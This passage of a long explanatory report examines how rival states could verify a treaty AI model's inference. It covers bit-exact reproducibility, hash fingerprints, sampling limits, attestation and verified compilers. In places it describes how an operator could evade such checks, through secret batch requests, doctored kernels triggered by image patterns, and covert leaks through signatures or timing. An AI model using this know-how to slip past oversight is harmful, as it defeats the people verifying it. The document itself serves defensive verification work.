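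With 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% of the answers to the 500 problems differed. But 32-bit arithmetic takes about twice the memory and time, so Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each multiplication.

### Chance, and results that only look random

The unpredictable order in which a graphics chip's cores finish does not normally cause such differences, although it is a common explanation for them. The order can change the result of an atomic add, in which each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it is ready, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that running a language model normally involves no atomic adds. The lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results every time.

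Answers to the same request usually vary because of the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip is handling together. The kernel library divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The same batch would give the same results again, but users can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times, with the randomness setting at zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are true. Answers that still matched at that point diverged later.

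A kernel is batch-invariant if the result for one request doesn't depend on how many others share the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical to one another.

Operators often make a model choose its words partly at random, but these choices can be repeatable too, because the software generates the random numbers from a starting number called a seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, a program for running models, that always makes the same choices from the same input and seed.

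### The cost of repeatable answers

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to batch size. In a test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab took 26 seconds to process 1,000 requests with the standard software, 55 with its first repeatable version and 42 after improving one kernel. LMSYS then reduced the average slowdown from about 62% to 34%.

A single request that needs a repeatable answer can also force its whole batch onto the slower kernels. In *LLM-42* (2026), this cut the number of tokens the server produced per second by 56%. The paper proposes answering with fast kernels, checking the result with repeatable ones and going back if they disagree. *CoRun* (2026) suggests padding batches to a standard size so that the fast kernels always divide the work in the same way.

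The Chinese company DeepSeek went further with its V4 model. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), it replaced Nvidia's cuBLAS library with its own and made both training and inference repeatable whatever the batch size. DeepSeek reports that its multiplications are usually as fast as a standard method whose results can vary with batch size. Speed matters less for a treaty model, so its operators could process images one at a time and avoid the batch problem.

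Batch-invariant kernels still give different results if the operator changes the number of chips. In a large model, each multiplication often has to be split among several chips, which add up their own parts and then combine the subtotals. One chip might add eight numbers from left to right, while two chips would compute (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) + (*e* + *f* + *g* + *h*). Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solved this by always adding numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, so that the grouping is the same for one chip as for eight.

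One test covered 12 combinations of chip count and batch size. With ordinary kernels, one Qwen model gave 12 different answers to every AIME problem. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to about eight, and the new method reduced it to one. Using both made the model 22% to 63% slower.

Changing the type of chip is harder to deal with, because Nvidia's chips do most multiplications in special circuits called tensor cores, which round differently in each generation, and Nvidia doesn't publish the details. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, instead used the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which follow a public standard. When they also fixed the order of addition, three generations of Nvidia chip gave identical results in all seven tests. The tests covered only multiplications by the model's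 weights, but these make up most of the model's computation.

Cooper and colleagues also had to turn off autotuning, in which the software times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. When they ran the same search on three types of chip, it picked the same version on all three for only three of nine multiplication sizes. Repeating the search on one chip changed the choice for one of the nine. Two states could therefore install identical software but run different kernels.

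They also traced some differences to the prompt rather than to arithmetic. One Llama model's template adds today's date to the instructions before each question, so tests that ran past midnight compared slightly different inputs. This alone made as many as 37.6% of the answers appear to depend on the chip. Inspectors should record the exact text that reaches the model, including anything the software adds.

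### Which changes alter the results

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) instead leaves the fast kernels unchanged. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, intended the method for agreements between rival nations. An operator would report what its machines computed and under what conditions, and a verifier would recreate those conditions and recompute a sample.

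Cankaya ran standard software on rented Nvidia chips. Repeated runs gave bit-identical results as long as the chip type, software versions, weight format, batch size and division of work among the chips stayed the same. The exceptions came from kernels with atomic adds, which Cankaya found only in some software for models with weights compressed to small integers. Switching to another kernel made one compressed Qwen model repeatable.

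The table shows what happened when Cankaya changed one condition at a time.

| Change | Were the results still bit-exact? |
|---|---|
| Another chip of the same type, from a different cloud company | Yes |
| H100 chip to the newer H200 | Yes |
| A100 chip to H100 | No |
| Different text in the other requests in the batch | Yes |
| Different number of requests in the batch | Usually not, but yes when processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens |
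| Minor firmware differences | Yes |
| CUDA 12.8 to 12.9, on an A100 | Yes |
| CUDA 11.8 to 12.1, on an A100 | No: hidden states differed by 1% to 5% |

CUDA is Nvidia's toolkit for programming its chips and includes the cuBLAS library. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. The percentage change in hidden states is the distance between the old and new lists, treated as vectors, divided by the old list's length. For example, moving from (3, 4) to (3.1, 4) is a distance of 0.1 divided by a length of 5, or 2%. This percentage doesn't measure how many answers changed, since a 5% shift might leave every word the same or might reverse a close choice early in the answer.

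Cankaya traced the larger change to cuBLAS 12.0, which began selecting different kernels for the same multiplications. Its release notes list several kernel changes, including a bug fix. The notes for the 12.9 update list no additions for the A100, which is consistent with the identical results on that chip, but the update could still change results on another chip. The evidence on firmware is weaker because Cankaya gives little detail about which versions differed.

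Driver updates can also change the results. Yang and colleagues point out that the driver sometimes does the final translation of a kernel, so a new driver can produce different instructions from the same file. They also note that PyTorch's promise of repeatable results covers only one release on one platform.

The simplest protection is to pin every version, that is, to record exactly what the system runs and allow nothing else. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that does this. Each request specifies the hash of the software package, the type of chip, the driver version and the random seed. In 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, all the result hashes matched. None matched between an A100 and an H100, although the scores differed by only about one part in ten million. The developers have an interest in reporting success, but their results agree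 with Cankaya's.

Faulty memory also caused mismatches in Alves and colleagues' tests, which they fixed by turning on error correction. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite studies that found no more than about one to thirty random memory errors per billion hours of use. Such errors should rarely matter, but one defective chip can cause far more. Inspectors who find a mismatch should repeat the calculation on another chip of the same type before accusing anyone.

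Pinning also makes it easier to test an update. The states can run a fixed set of inputs through the old and new versions and compare the hashes. If they install a new driver and a new kernel library separately, they can see which one caused a difference.

### Reproducing a graphics chip on an ordinary processor

A verifier would normally need the same type of chip as the operator to repeat a calculation exactly. Cankaya wrote an emulator that does this on an ordinary processor by copying every rounding step the chip performs.

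Some of those steps happen inside the tensor cores. On an A100, the smallest unit adds eight products to a running total in one operation. It aligns the nine numbers to the largest, keeps a 26-bit window and drops the bits outside it. Other researchers had already worked out these rules by experiment. The chip approximates exponentials and similar functions, so Cankaya tried every possible 32-bit input and stored the results. The table for exponentials alone takes up 4 gigabytes.

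The emulator must also add numbers in the same order as the software. This was difficult for cuBLAS because its code is secret, but the library has functions that reveal which kernel it would choose for a given multiplication. Cankaya used these functions to catalogue kernels and found that the catalogued kernels followed four patterns of addition.

Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers. Each layer has two main parts. The emulator matched every number for one part on four types of chip, and all 71 million numbers for the other in a test on the A100. It also matched a complete run through the model on the A100 for short inputs. The main failure was on the H100 with a 100-token input, where 37.9% of the numbers in one step differed. In that case, cuBLAS had chosen a kernel from a secret family that Cankaya had not modelled.

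Later work suggests this gap can be closed. Three months afterwards, Yang and colleagues reproduced cuBLAS's multiplications on the H100 and on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, matching every bit except where they had found a bug in cuBLAS. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) had separately used an ordinary processor to reproduce the multiplications of tensor cores from three generations of chip. A state may therefore be able to check a closed library's results without seeing its source code.

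An emulator built from measurements of a chip will copy the chip's mistakes. If Nvidia's exponential function were wrong for one input in four billion, Cankaya's table would contain the same error. A match therefore shows that the chip behaves as it did when Cankaya measured it, but not that it calculates correctly.

### Rounding as a fingerprint

Rounding errors in one layer affect the calculations in the next, so the final hidden state depends on nearly everything below the model. Cankaya proposes that the operator hash this state and supply the hash with the answer. If the verifier recreates the reported conditions and gets a different hash, something in the report is wrong. The operator might have used another version of CUDA, modified a kernel, or added secret requests to the batch, which would change the batch size and therefore the rounding. The method requires little extra record-keeping,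 since the batch size is one whole number per step.

Batch-invariant kernels make a calculation easier to repeat, but they would destroy part of this evidence by removing any sign of extra requests from the results. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results vary with whatever the inspectors want to check.

The fingerprint is much less useful if the verifier has a different type of chip and no exact emulator. Cankaya compared the effects of various changes with the ordinary difference between an A100 and an H100. Compressing the weights with a different method had more than 20 times the effect of changing the chip, and computing attention with a different method had 5 to 10 times the effect, so both were easy to detect. Changing the batch size, the number of chips or one kernel setting had about the same effect as changing the chip, so the verifier could not detect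 those changes.

Cankaya tested only Nvidia chips and did not cover training, which uses atomic adds more often. The emulator also handles only models that use all their weights for every token, whereas most leading models use only a fraction of them at a time. Cankaya found that several of these partial-use models gave bit-identical results on repeated runs, and expects the emulator to extend to them.

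For two rival states, a bigger limitation is that the declared software may itself contain a back door, and the fingerprint only shows whether the operator ran that software. If Washington had planted a doctored kernel in a release that both states approved, Beijing would run the same kernel when it repeated the calculation, and the hashes would match. Code that steals data without changing the model's numbers would not change the hash either. If someone secretly replaced an approved kernel with one that reacts only to a certain pattern of reflectors, the hash would change only for images containing that pattern.

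### How much a random sample can show

Suppose a fraction *p* of the operator's answers would fail to match when recomputed, and the verifier checks *n* of them at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − *p* of finding nothing wrong, so the probability that all *n* find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest mismatch rate that would still have a 5% chance of escaping notice is given by

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

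*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* random checks find no mismatches, the verifier can be 95% confident that the mismatch rate is below about 3/*n*. With 300 checks the limit is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. The total number of answers hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a busy system needn't require more checks than a quiet one. Cankaya estimates that three server processors could recompute 3,200 long answers from a large model in a day, before allowing for the emulator's overhead. That overhead would raise the number of processors to at least 30.

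The rule works only if the operator can't predict or influence which answers the verifier will check. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator first hand over hashes of its records, and that the verifier then choose from the hashes without seeing the data. This would commit the operator to every answer before it learns which ones the verifier has chosen.

Random sampling is good at catching changes that affect many answers, such as an undeclared library update or a cheaper model substituted for the approved one, but poor at catching changes that affect only a few. Suppose the treaty model examines 5,000 images a week, or 260,000 a year, and inspectors recompute 3,000 of them without finding a mismatch. They can be confident that the mismatch rate is below 0.1%, but that still allows up to 260 false answers a year. A state may need to falsify only two to hide the movement of one convoy.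 The sample would have about a 2.3% chance of including at least one of those two images, and inspectors would have to check about 78% of all images to raise that chance to 95%.

Comparing the code can cover inputs that a sample would miss. Yang and colleagues wrote a checker that can prove that two compiled kernels give the same bits for every input. It sometimes fails to recognize equivalent kernels, but it never passes a pair whose outputs differ. Two states could use it to confirm that an update had left a kernel's arithmetic unchanged. For Nvidia chips, though, it examines the code before ptxas translates it, so it would miss errors like those Lebar found.

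### Recomputing every answer that matters

If inspectors would need to check 78% of the images to catch two false answers, they might as well check them all, since a treaty model's workload is small enough to allow it. They should include the images for which the model raised no alert, because a state hiding a violation would want the model to raise none.

They should also use an independent stack, because a second run on the same software would repeat any planted change. Beijing could run the agreed weights on hardware it controls, with a framework, compiler and kernels that Washington did not supply. A trigger in Washington's kernels would affect only one of the two answers. To go unnoticed, an attacker would have to plant matching triggers in both stacks, just as an attacker would have to subvert both compilers to defeat Wheeler's test.

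Two independent stacks will round differently, so their hashes won't match. Comparing the full text of the answers is not much better, because everything after the first different word may differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by running the operator's answer through the verifier's copy of the model. At each token, the verifier checks which token its copy would have chosen with the same preceding text and random seed. If the choice differs from the operator's, the verifier measures how much higher its copy scored its own choice. A tiny gap is probably due to rounding, while a large one needs another explanation.

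More than 98% of tokens matched in the tests. The method needed only 300 tokens to reliably detect that an operator had compressed the weights to 4 bits. It was less sensitive when the honest machines used different types of chip, because this widened the range of acceptable results. With mixed chips, it had trouble detecting a small increase in the randomness setting for one Qwen model.

Karvonen and colleagues average the differences over many tokens. This suits a change that affects the whole answer, but it could hide a planted change that affects only one word. Inspectors of a treaty model should therefore also check the largest single difference and the final decision, as they would when testing a compiled model. An attacker could keep the change as small as ordinary rounding, but it could then reverse only near-ties, which the states had left for people to decide.

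Baker and colleagues suggest converting the model's weights and calculations to whole numbers so that different stacks give exactly the same results. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, unless a running total becomes too large for the chip to store. For example, if a chip replaces anything above 127 with 127, then (127 + 50) − 50 comes out as 77, while 127 + (50 − 50) is 127. Chips can avoid this by wrapping around to the lowest number instead of stopping at the highest. Both stacks must also round divisions in the same way. The conversion would slightly change the model, so the states would have to test and approve the whole-number version. They could then treat any mismatch that persisted on a second run as a fault or tampering, because they would no longer have to allow for rounding differences that could hide an attack.

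An independent software stack cannot reveal a back door in the weights, because both sides use the same weights. It may also be less independent than it looks if both states build on PyTorch. When the two stacks disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong, so each government can blame the other's software. Analysts from both countries could settle a question about a chain across a road by examining the radar images themselves.

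## Drivers, firmware and chips that neither side can rebuild

Running every image twice on separate hardware takes a lot of work. Two states could avoid some of it if they could check the driver, firmware and chip the way they check other software, by reading the source and building from it themselves. On an Nvidia machine, they can do this for only one part of the driver.

### What Nvidia publishes

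Part of Nvidia's Linux driver runs inside the operating system's kernel, and part runs alongside ordinary programs in user space. Nvidia publishes the source code of the kernel part, which consists of five modules. It also ships a closed version of these modules built from the same code, but its Blackwell and later chips work only with the open version.

Each state can therefore build the kernel modules with a copy of GCC or Clang that it trusts. However, Nvidia said in the notes to an earlier release that it produces the published source by processing an internal code base, so outsiders don't see exactly what its engineers write. The installer also contains a prebuilt copy of the modules, which a state would have to replace with its own build.

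All parts of Nvidia's driver must come from the same release, as the company said when it first published the modules' source code. To get a security fix in the part they can read, the states must also accept new versions of the parts they can't.

One of those parts is firmware. Recent Nvidia chips contain a small processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), that starts and manages the chip. According to Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*, the GSP's software comes with each driver as binary files. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes the company's engineers describing the driver as split between the host computer's processor and the GSP. The public source covers only the host's part. On some older chips, operators can turn the GSP firmware off, but only if they use the closed kernel modules.

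The CUDA toolkit is closed too, including cuBLAS and the GPU compiler. Debian warns in its package notice that the toolkit's binaries come without source and that nobody may modify them.

| Part of Nvidia's stack | Public source? | Can a state build its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel modules | Yes | Yes |
| User-space driver, including a built-in compiler | No | No |
| GSP firmware | No | No |
| cuBLAS and similar maths libraries | No | No, but it can write replacements, as DeepSeek did |
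| First stage of the GPU compiler | No | No, but open compilers such as Triton can do the same job |
| Last stage of the GPU compiler | No | No |

Under Nvidia's *End User License Agreement* (2025), users may not decompile or disassemble the toolkit. A government might do so in secret, but a joint inspectorate that wanted to present its findings would need the company's permission. Nvidia can also end the licence if it decides to stop providing the software in a country, and users must then destroy their copies. The company limits its liability to $10 and says it has not tested the toolkit for military or other life-critical uses. Given these terms, two states would need a contract of their own.

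Washington would have as much reason to worry about the compiler for Huawei's Ascend chips as Beijing has to worry about Nvidia's. In September 2025 Huawei promised to publish most of CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, by the end of the year. But it promised only open interfaces for the compiler, which let other programs use it without revealing how it works.

### When a driver update is also a compiler update

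Nvidia's tools compile GPU code in two stages. According to Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing*, the first stage produces PTX, which is instructions for an imaginary chip. The second turns PTX into machine code for a real chip. Machine code for one major generation of chip won't run on the next, so developers often ship a program with machine code for several chips and a copy of the PTX.

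If the driver finds no machine code that suits the chip, it compiles the PTX itself when the program starts or first needs the code. A program from 2018 can therefore run on a chip from 2025. Nvidia's July 2026 compiler manual still includes a command that leaves the last stage of compilation to the driver (Nvidia, 2026).

The driver saves the machine code it produces to avoid repeating the work, but after an upgrade it discards the saved code and compiles everything again. Nvidia's *CUDA Pro Tip* presents this as a benefit because programs get the improvements in the new driver's compiler.

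Two states could therefore approve a new driver and find that the hashes of the treaty program, the weights and every library still match, even though the chip is now running different machine code. The new driver's compiler could have a bug or a back door, and Wheeler's double-compiling can't test it without the source code.

The states can keep the driver's compiler out of the process by compiling everything in advance with the library described in Nvidia's *PTX Compiler APIs*. They could then hash the finished machine code and leave the PTX out of the program. An operator can change one setting to make the driver ignore the machine code and compile the PTX instead, but without any PTX the program would fail to load, which everyone would notice.

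This is a cheap precaution, and I would be surprised if a serious agreement omitted it.

Compiling in advance has limits, though. The compiler is still Nvidia's, and a malicious driver could alter the machine code while loading it onto the chip.

### Remote attestation and the chip maker's keys

States that can't read a machine's firmware can still use remote attestation to check, from a distance, whether the machine is running the version they approved.

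1. In the factory, the maker puts a secret key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it hashes each piece of firmware before running it.
3. The inspector sends the chip a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old reply.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with its secret key.
5. The inspector checks the signature and certificate, then compares the hashes with an approved list.

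Confidential computing adds encryption, so that even the machine's operator can't read the data. Suppose Beijing wants the model to examine a secret image on a machine in Virginia. It sends the encrypted image, checks the machine by attestation, and only then sends the decryption key to its protected part. The answer also comes back encrypted. Harack and colleagues point out that both sides could review the shared code in such a system while each kept its own data hidden.

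All of this depends on who controls the keys. Anyone who controlled Nvidia's certificate-signing key could certify a secret key held by an ordinary program, which could then answer every challenge correctly and pass as a chip running approved firmware. Nvidia could do this, and so could a government that compelled it to help, so Beijing would be relying on an American company to prove that Washington had not cheated.

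Even an honest reply shows only that the firmware has the approved hash, not that it is free of back doors.

The state operating the chips could also tamper with them. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design confidential computing on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A state with the machines in its own laboratory might extract a chip's key and use it to forge replies. Inspectors could make this harder by challenging every important component every few seconds, since a chip on a laboratory bench would fail to reply. But AI chips often break down, so a missed reply is weak evidence of tampering.

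Baker and colleagues think on-chip security features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method they considered, but they list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with this approach. They want chip makers to adopt openly published and heavily vetted designs for these features. Both states could then read the design, but they would still need to know that the factory had followed it.

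### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature, but it published no technical evidence.

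Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips also had no kill switches or spyware, and that adding them would help hackers.

Outsiders had no good way to test either side's claim. The H20's owners could watch for unexpected messages leaving their machines, but a back door waiting for a command would send none.

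Lawmakers had in fact proposed tracking chips, introducing the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers taking advanced ones to China. One option is to send the chip a signed challenge, much as in attestation, and time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 2 milliseconds of sending the challenge, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy.

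The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

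A version of the bill that a House committee passed in March might not require any change to the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its definition of a security mechanism, which includes periodic on-site audits as well as software, firmware and hardware. The Commerce Department would choose among these and have up to a year to impose a requirement. Audits would suit a treaty data centre better than timed replies, because timed replies need a connection to the outside world.

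Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. One of them is probably the Chip Security Act. Another would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The US government still allows sales of the older H200 case by case.

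If Washington required a firmware mechanism for location checks, Beijing would know that the US could legally dictate what goes into firmware that China can't read. That requirement would not show that the H20 had a back door, and a chip that only signs a timed challenge can't change a model's answers.

### Why inspectors can't clear a finished chip

China could have cut open an H20 to inspect it. But Harack and colleagues explain that an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and that nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. An inspector would have to photograph one layer with a scanning microscope, strip it away and photograph the next. It isn't clear that even this would work on a leading chip.

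The inspector would also need the chip's design to compare the pictures with. Nvidia keeps its designs secret, and Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to its design as an open research problem. Some sabotage also barely shows in the layout. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed how to weaken a chip's random-number generator by changing only the impurities that manufacturers add to silicon, without adding or moving any circuits.

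An inspection that destroys a chip can show only that the destroyed chip was clean. Nobody can prove that two chips are identical, so the factory could have altered the next one.

Sampling is less likely to catch an attacker who needs only a few altered chips. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and inspectors destroy 300 at random to examine them, using a method that never misses an alteration. If the attacker needs 100 altered chips, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the attacker needs only one, their chance is 3%. Harack and colleagues give an example in which one is enough, where an altered chip gets inside a trusted group of machines and reads their unencrypted data.

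The two states could instead watch the chips being designed and made, but this would expose trade secrets that Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC, guard closely. They could also use much simpler chips. Inspectors can reliably image old single-layer designs with large features, and warhead inspectors have turned to old processors for similar reasons. But such chips are far too slow to run a large model.

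### Comparing answers instead of chips

The main alternative to agreeing on a chip is for each state to repeat the calculation on hardware it trusts and compare its results with the other's. Cankaya, who wrote the emulator that reproduces Nvidia's rounding, has drafted a plan for doing this inside a rival's data centre.

The inspection relies on optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide the light in one fibre between two others. A splitter has no electronics, so nobody can hide a program in it. Every cable into or out of the inspected data centre passes through a splitter, which sends a copy of the traffic to a computer belonging to the inspecting state.

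Suppose China is inspecting a data centre in Virginia. China's computer in the building receives every answer, but it may send out only a running count, a hash of the traffic and a signature. It sends these by pulses of light to the American operators, who calculate the hash themselves before forwarding the message. China gets a permanent record of what left the building without learning the contents.

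Beijing later picks an answer to check. The operators bring the original image, the weights and anything else the calculation needs into a sealed room, where an American computer and a Chinese one each repeat it. Only a signed verdict leaves the room, stating whether the answer was reproducible and within the treaty's rules. Beijing can choose answers at random and apply the 3/*n* rule, or check everything if the workload is small.

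With independent stacks, a trigger on one side would affect only one of the two answers, whether the back door was in Nvidia's kernels, firmware or chips. Neither state would therefore need to find the back door or even know which layer it was in. Separate hardware also gives some protection against a kill switch, since one supplier could not disable both computers.

Parts of the draft plan still need much more work. The two computers must produce identical results, bit for bit, on different chips, which requires an exact emulator or whole-number arithmetic. Training is harder to check than inference because thousands of chips exchange data constantly, and repeating even a short stretch could occupy the whole data centre. Training in separate groups of chips that exchange results only occasionally might solve this, because inspectors could then repeat one group's work.

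Inspectors must also be sure that data can leave only through the fibres. Harack and colleagues warn that transmitters keep getting smaller and that a small drone could carry one in. Hidden data can also leave through an approved cable. Recomputing an answer exactly would expose data hidden in its last digits, but not data hidden in its timing.

China's computer poses a similar risk to the Americans. Many signature methods allow several valid signatures for the same message, so the computer could leak secrets through its choice of signature. The states could prevent this by using a method that allows only one per message. They would also have to decide what happens to the computer afterwards. Because it would have processed secret images, it probably could never be returned to China, so Beijing might never be able to examine it for tampering.

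When the two computers disagree, the draft suggests bringing in a third from a neutral party or sending people. Sending people may be better, because so few countries make advanced AI chips that a neutral party would probably have to buy them from one of the suppliers in dispute.

The computer that hashes the traffic does much simpler work than the ones that run the model. In Cankaya's design, it hashes everything that passes in a fixed interval, so it doesn't need to recognize where one answer ends and the next begins. A simple processor could do this, perhaps one with circuit features large enough for both states to inspect, running a program short enough for both to read in full.

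## Using software small enough to read or to prove correct

In Cankaya's plan, the program that hashes the traffic could be short enough for both states to read. A program that runs a language model can also be short. PyTorch is large partly because it supports many kinds of model and chip, while software for a treaty needs to support only one of each. *llm.c*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains the early language model GPT-2 without PyTorch (245 megabytes) or Python (107 megabytes). Its version for ordinary processors is about 1,000 lines of C.

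Karpathy also wrote an inference program, a single C file that runs models of the Llama 2 design. The catalogue page *llama2.c* lists the file at about 970 lines. The program needs a C compiler and an operating system but no other AI software. Engineers from both countries could read it together in a few days, then build it with a compiler they had already double-compiled.

### What a small program gives up

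The inference program handles one family of text models, so a treaty model that reads radar images would need its own program. It also runs on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. According to SourceForge's *llama2.c* page, it stores weights as 32-bit numbers, which in practice limits it to models with no more than about 7 billion weights.

Those weights take up 28 gigabytes, and the processor must read all of them to produce each token. A desktop computer that reads 50 gigabytes a second would need 0.56 seconds per token, or a little over nine minutes for a 1,000-token answer. Five such machines could just about handle 5,000 images a week. A 500-gigabyte model that used all its weights for every token would take ten seconds per token and nearly three hours per answer. The same workload would then need about 83 machines, each with enough memory to hold the model, which two governments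 could afford.

A short program can be fast. Karpathy reports that the GPU version of *llm.c* trains about 7% faster than a recent version of PyTorch. But *llm.c*'s GPU version needs Nvidia's compiler and driver, which neither state can rebuild.

Developers usually train a model in PyTorch and convert the weights afterwards. A small inference program would still run any back door that training had put into those weights.

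### Whole numbers and their cost

Both states could read the program and still get different answers, because their chips might round differently. Fixed-point arithmetic avoids this by storing every number as a whole number of some fixed fraction. In hundredths, the weights of the chain model, 0.6 and 0.5, become 60 and 50. Tuesday's images, with *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.94, give

60 × 90 + 50 × 94 = 10,100.

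Any working processor gets exactly 10,100, whichever product it adds first. The alert threshold of 1 becomes 100 × 100 = 10,000, which is lower, so the model raises an alert.

With a coarser step the answer can change. In tenths, *a* and *b* both round to 9, and the score is

6 × 9 + 5 × 9 = 99

against a threshold of 100. There is no alert, and both states' machines agree on the wrong answer.

An 8-bit format has up to 256 levels, which is often enough, but a few unusually large values can make the steps between levels too wide for the smaller numbers. If the largest number in a list is 100, the steps must be about 0.8 wide, and everything below 0.4 becomes zero. Programmers reduce this error by giving each small group of numbers its own step size. Karpathy's 8-bit version does this, but it stores the step sizes as floating-point numbers, so it would need more work to give identical results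 on every machine. The states would also have to replace functions such as exponentials, perhaps with a table that both publish.

Totals too large for the chip to store are easy to rule out. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384, and a signed 32-bit total can reach about 2.1 billion, so a program can safely add about 130,000 products. The sums in most language models have fewer products than that.

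### What a verified compiler guarantees

Double-compiling can show that a compiler matches its source, but the source may still contain bugs. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), spent three years generating random C programs, compiling each with several compilers and comparing the outputs of the compiled programs. They reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the project that includes Clang. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point, including a version of GCC that miscompiled a comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255.

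CompCert is a C compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness. Its developers wrote the proof in Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks every step. The proof guarantees that the machine code does only what the C source allows. Writing it took a lot of work. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proof has eight times as many lines as the compiler.

The random tests still found six cases of wrong code, all from an early stage of CompCert that the proof didn't cover. Two more bugs, which the assembler caught, arose because CompCert's description of PowerPC processors omitted a limit on the size of one number. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the early stage. The 2011 development version was the only compiler the researchers tested in which they could find no wrong code, after about six processor-years of testing. It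 had none of the optimization bugs they had found in all the others.

The guarantee applies only to source code with a definite meaning. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of mistake after which a compiler may do anything. Yang, Chen and colleagues describe one in Google's Native Client, software for running untrusted programs safely. A routine rewrite made the code shift a 32-bit number by 32 places, which C leaves undefined, so the compiler removed a security check.

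CompCert also has to be compiled before anyone can use it, and the ordinary compiler that does this is outside the proof, so it could insert Thompson's back door. CakeML, a compiler for a language of the same name, closes this gap. Its developers defined it as a mathematical function inside a proof assistant, HOL4, and proved the function correct. They then had HOL4 evaluate the function on the compiler's own source, which produced the compiler's machine code and a proof about those exact bytes. The drawback for a treaty is that CakeML doesn't compile C, so programmers would have to write the software in CakeML's language.

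### Checking what an untrusted compiler produced

A proof can also cover a single finished executable, regardless of whose compiler produced it. seL4 is an operating-system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of C that isolates programs on the same machine from each other. Its first proof, finished in 2009 after about 20 person-years of work, covered the C source. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein extended the proof to the machine code GCC had compiled from that source.

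"Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel" (2013) describes a check that the compiled seL4 kernel matches its C source. The method uses a detailed model of the ARM processor to turn each function in the executable into a mathematical description. It also turns each C function into a description, and automatic solvers then check that the two agree for every input. This removes the need to trust GCC, because a bug or back door that changed a function's behaviour would make the comparison fail. The check leaves out the start-up code and some parts written directly in assembly language.

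Checking each result GCC produces may be more useful to two rivals than a verified compiler, since they can keep using GCC. The seL4 kernel could also separate one state's software from the other's on a shared machine. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the kernel's proofs, finished showing that its code for 64-bit ARM processors stops programs from learning information without authorization. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

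Updates are slow, though, because new code needs new proofs. In June, Proofcraft finished the central proof for a version of seL4 that includes its largest new feature, but only for RISC-V processors. Proofcraft said the work had taken years.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

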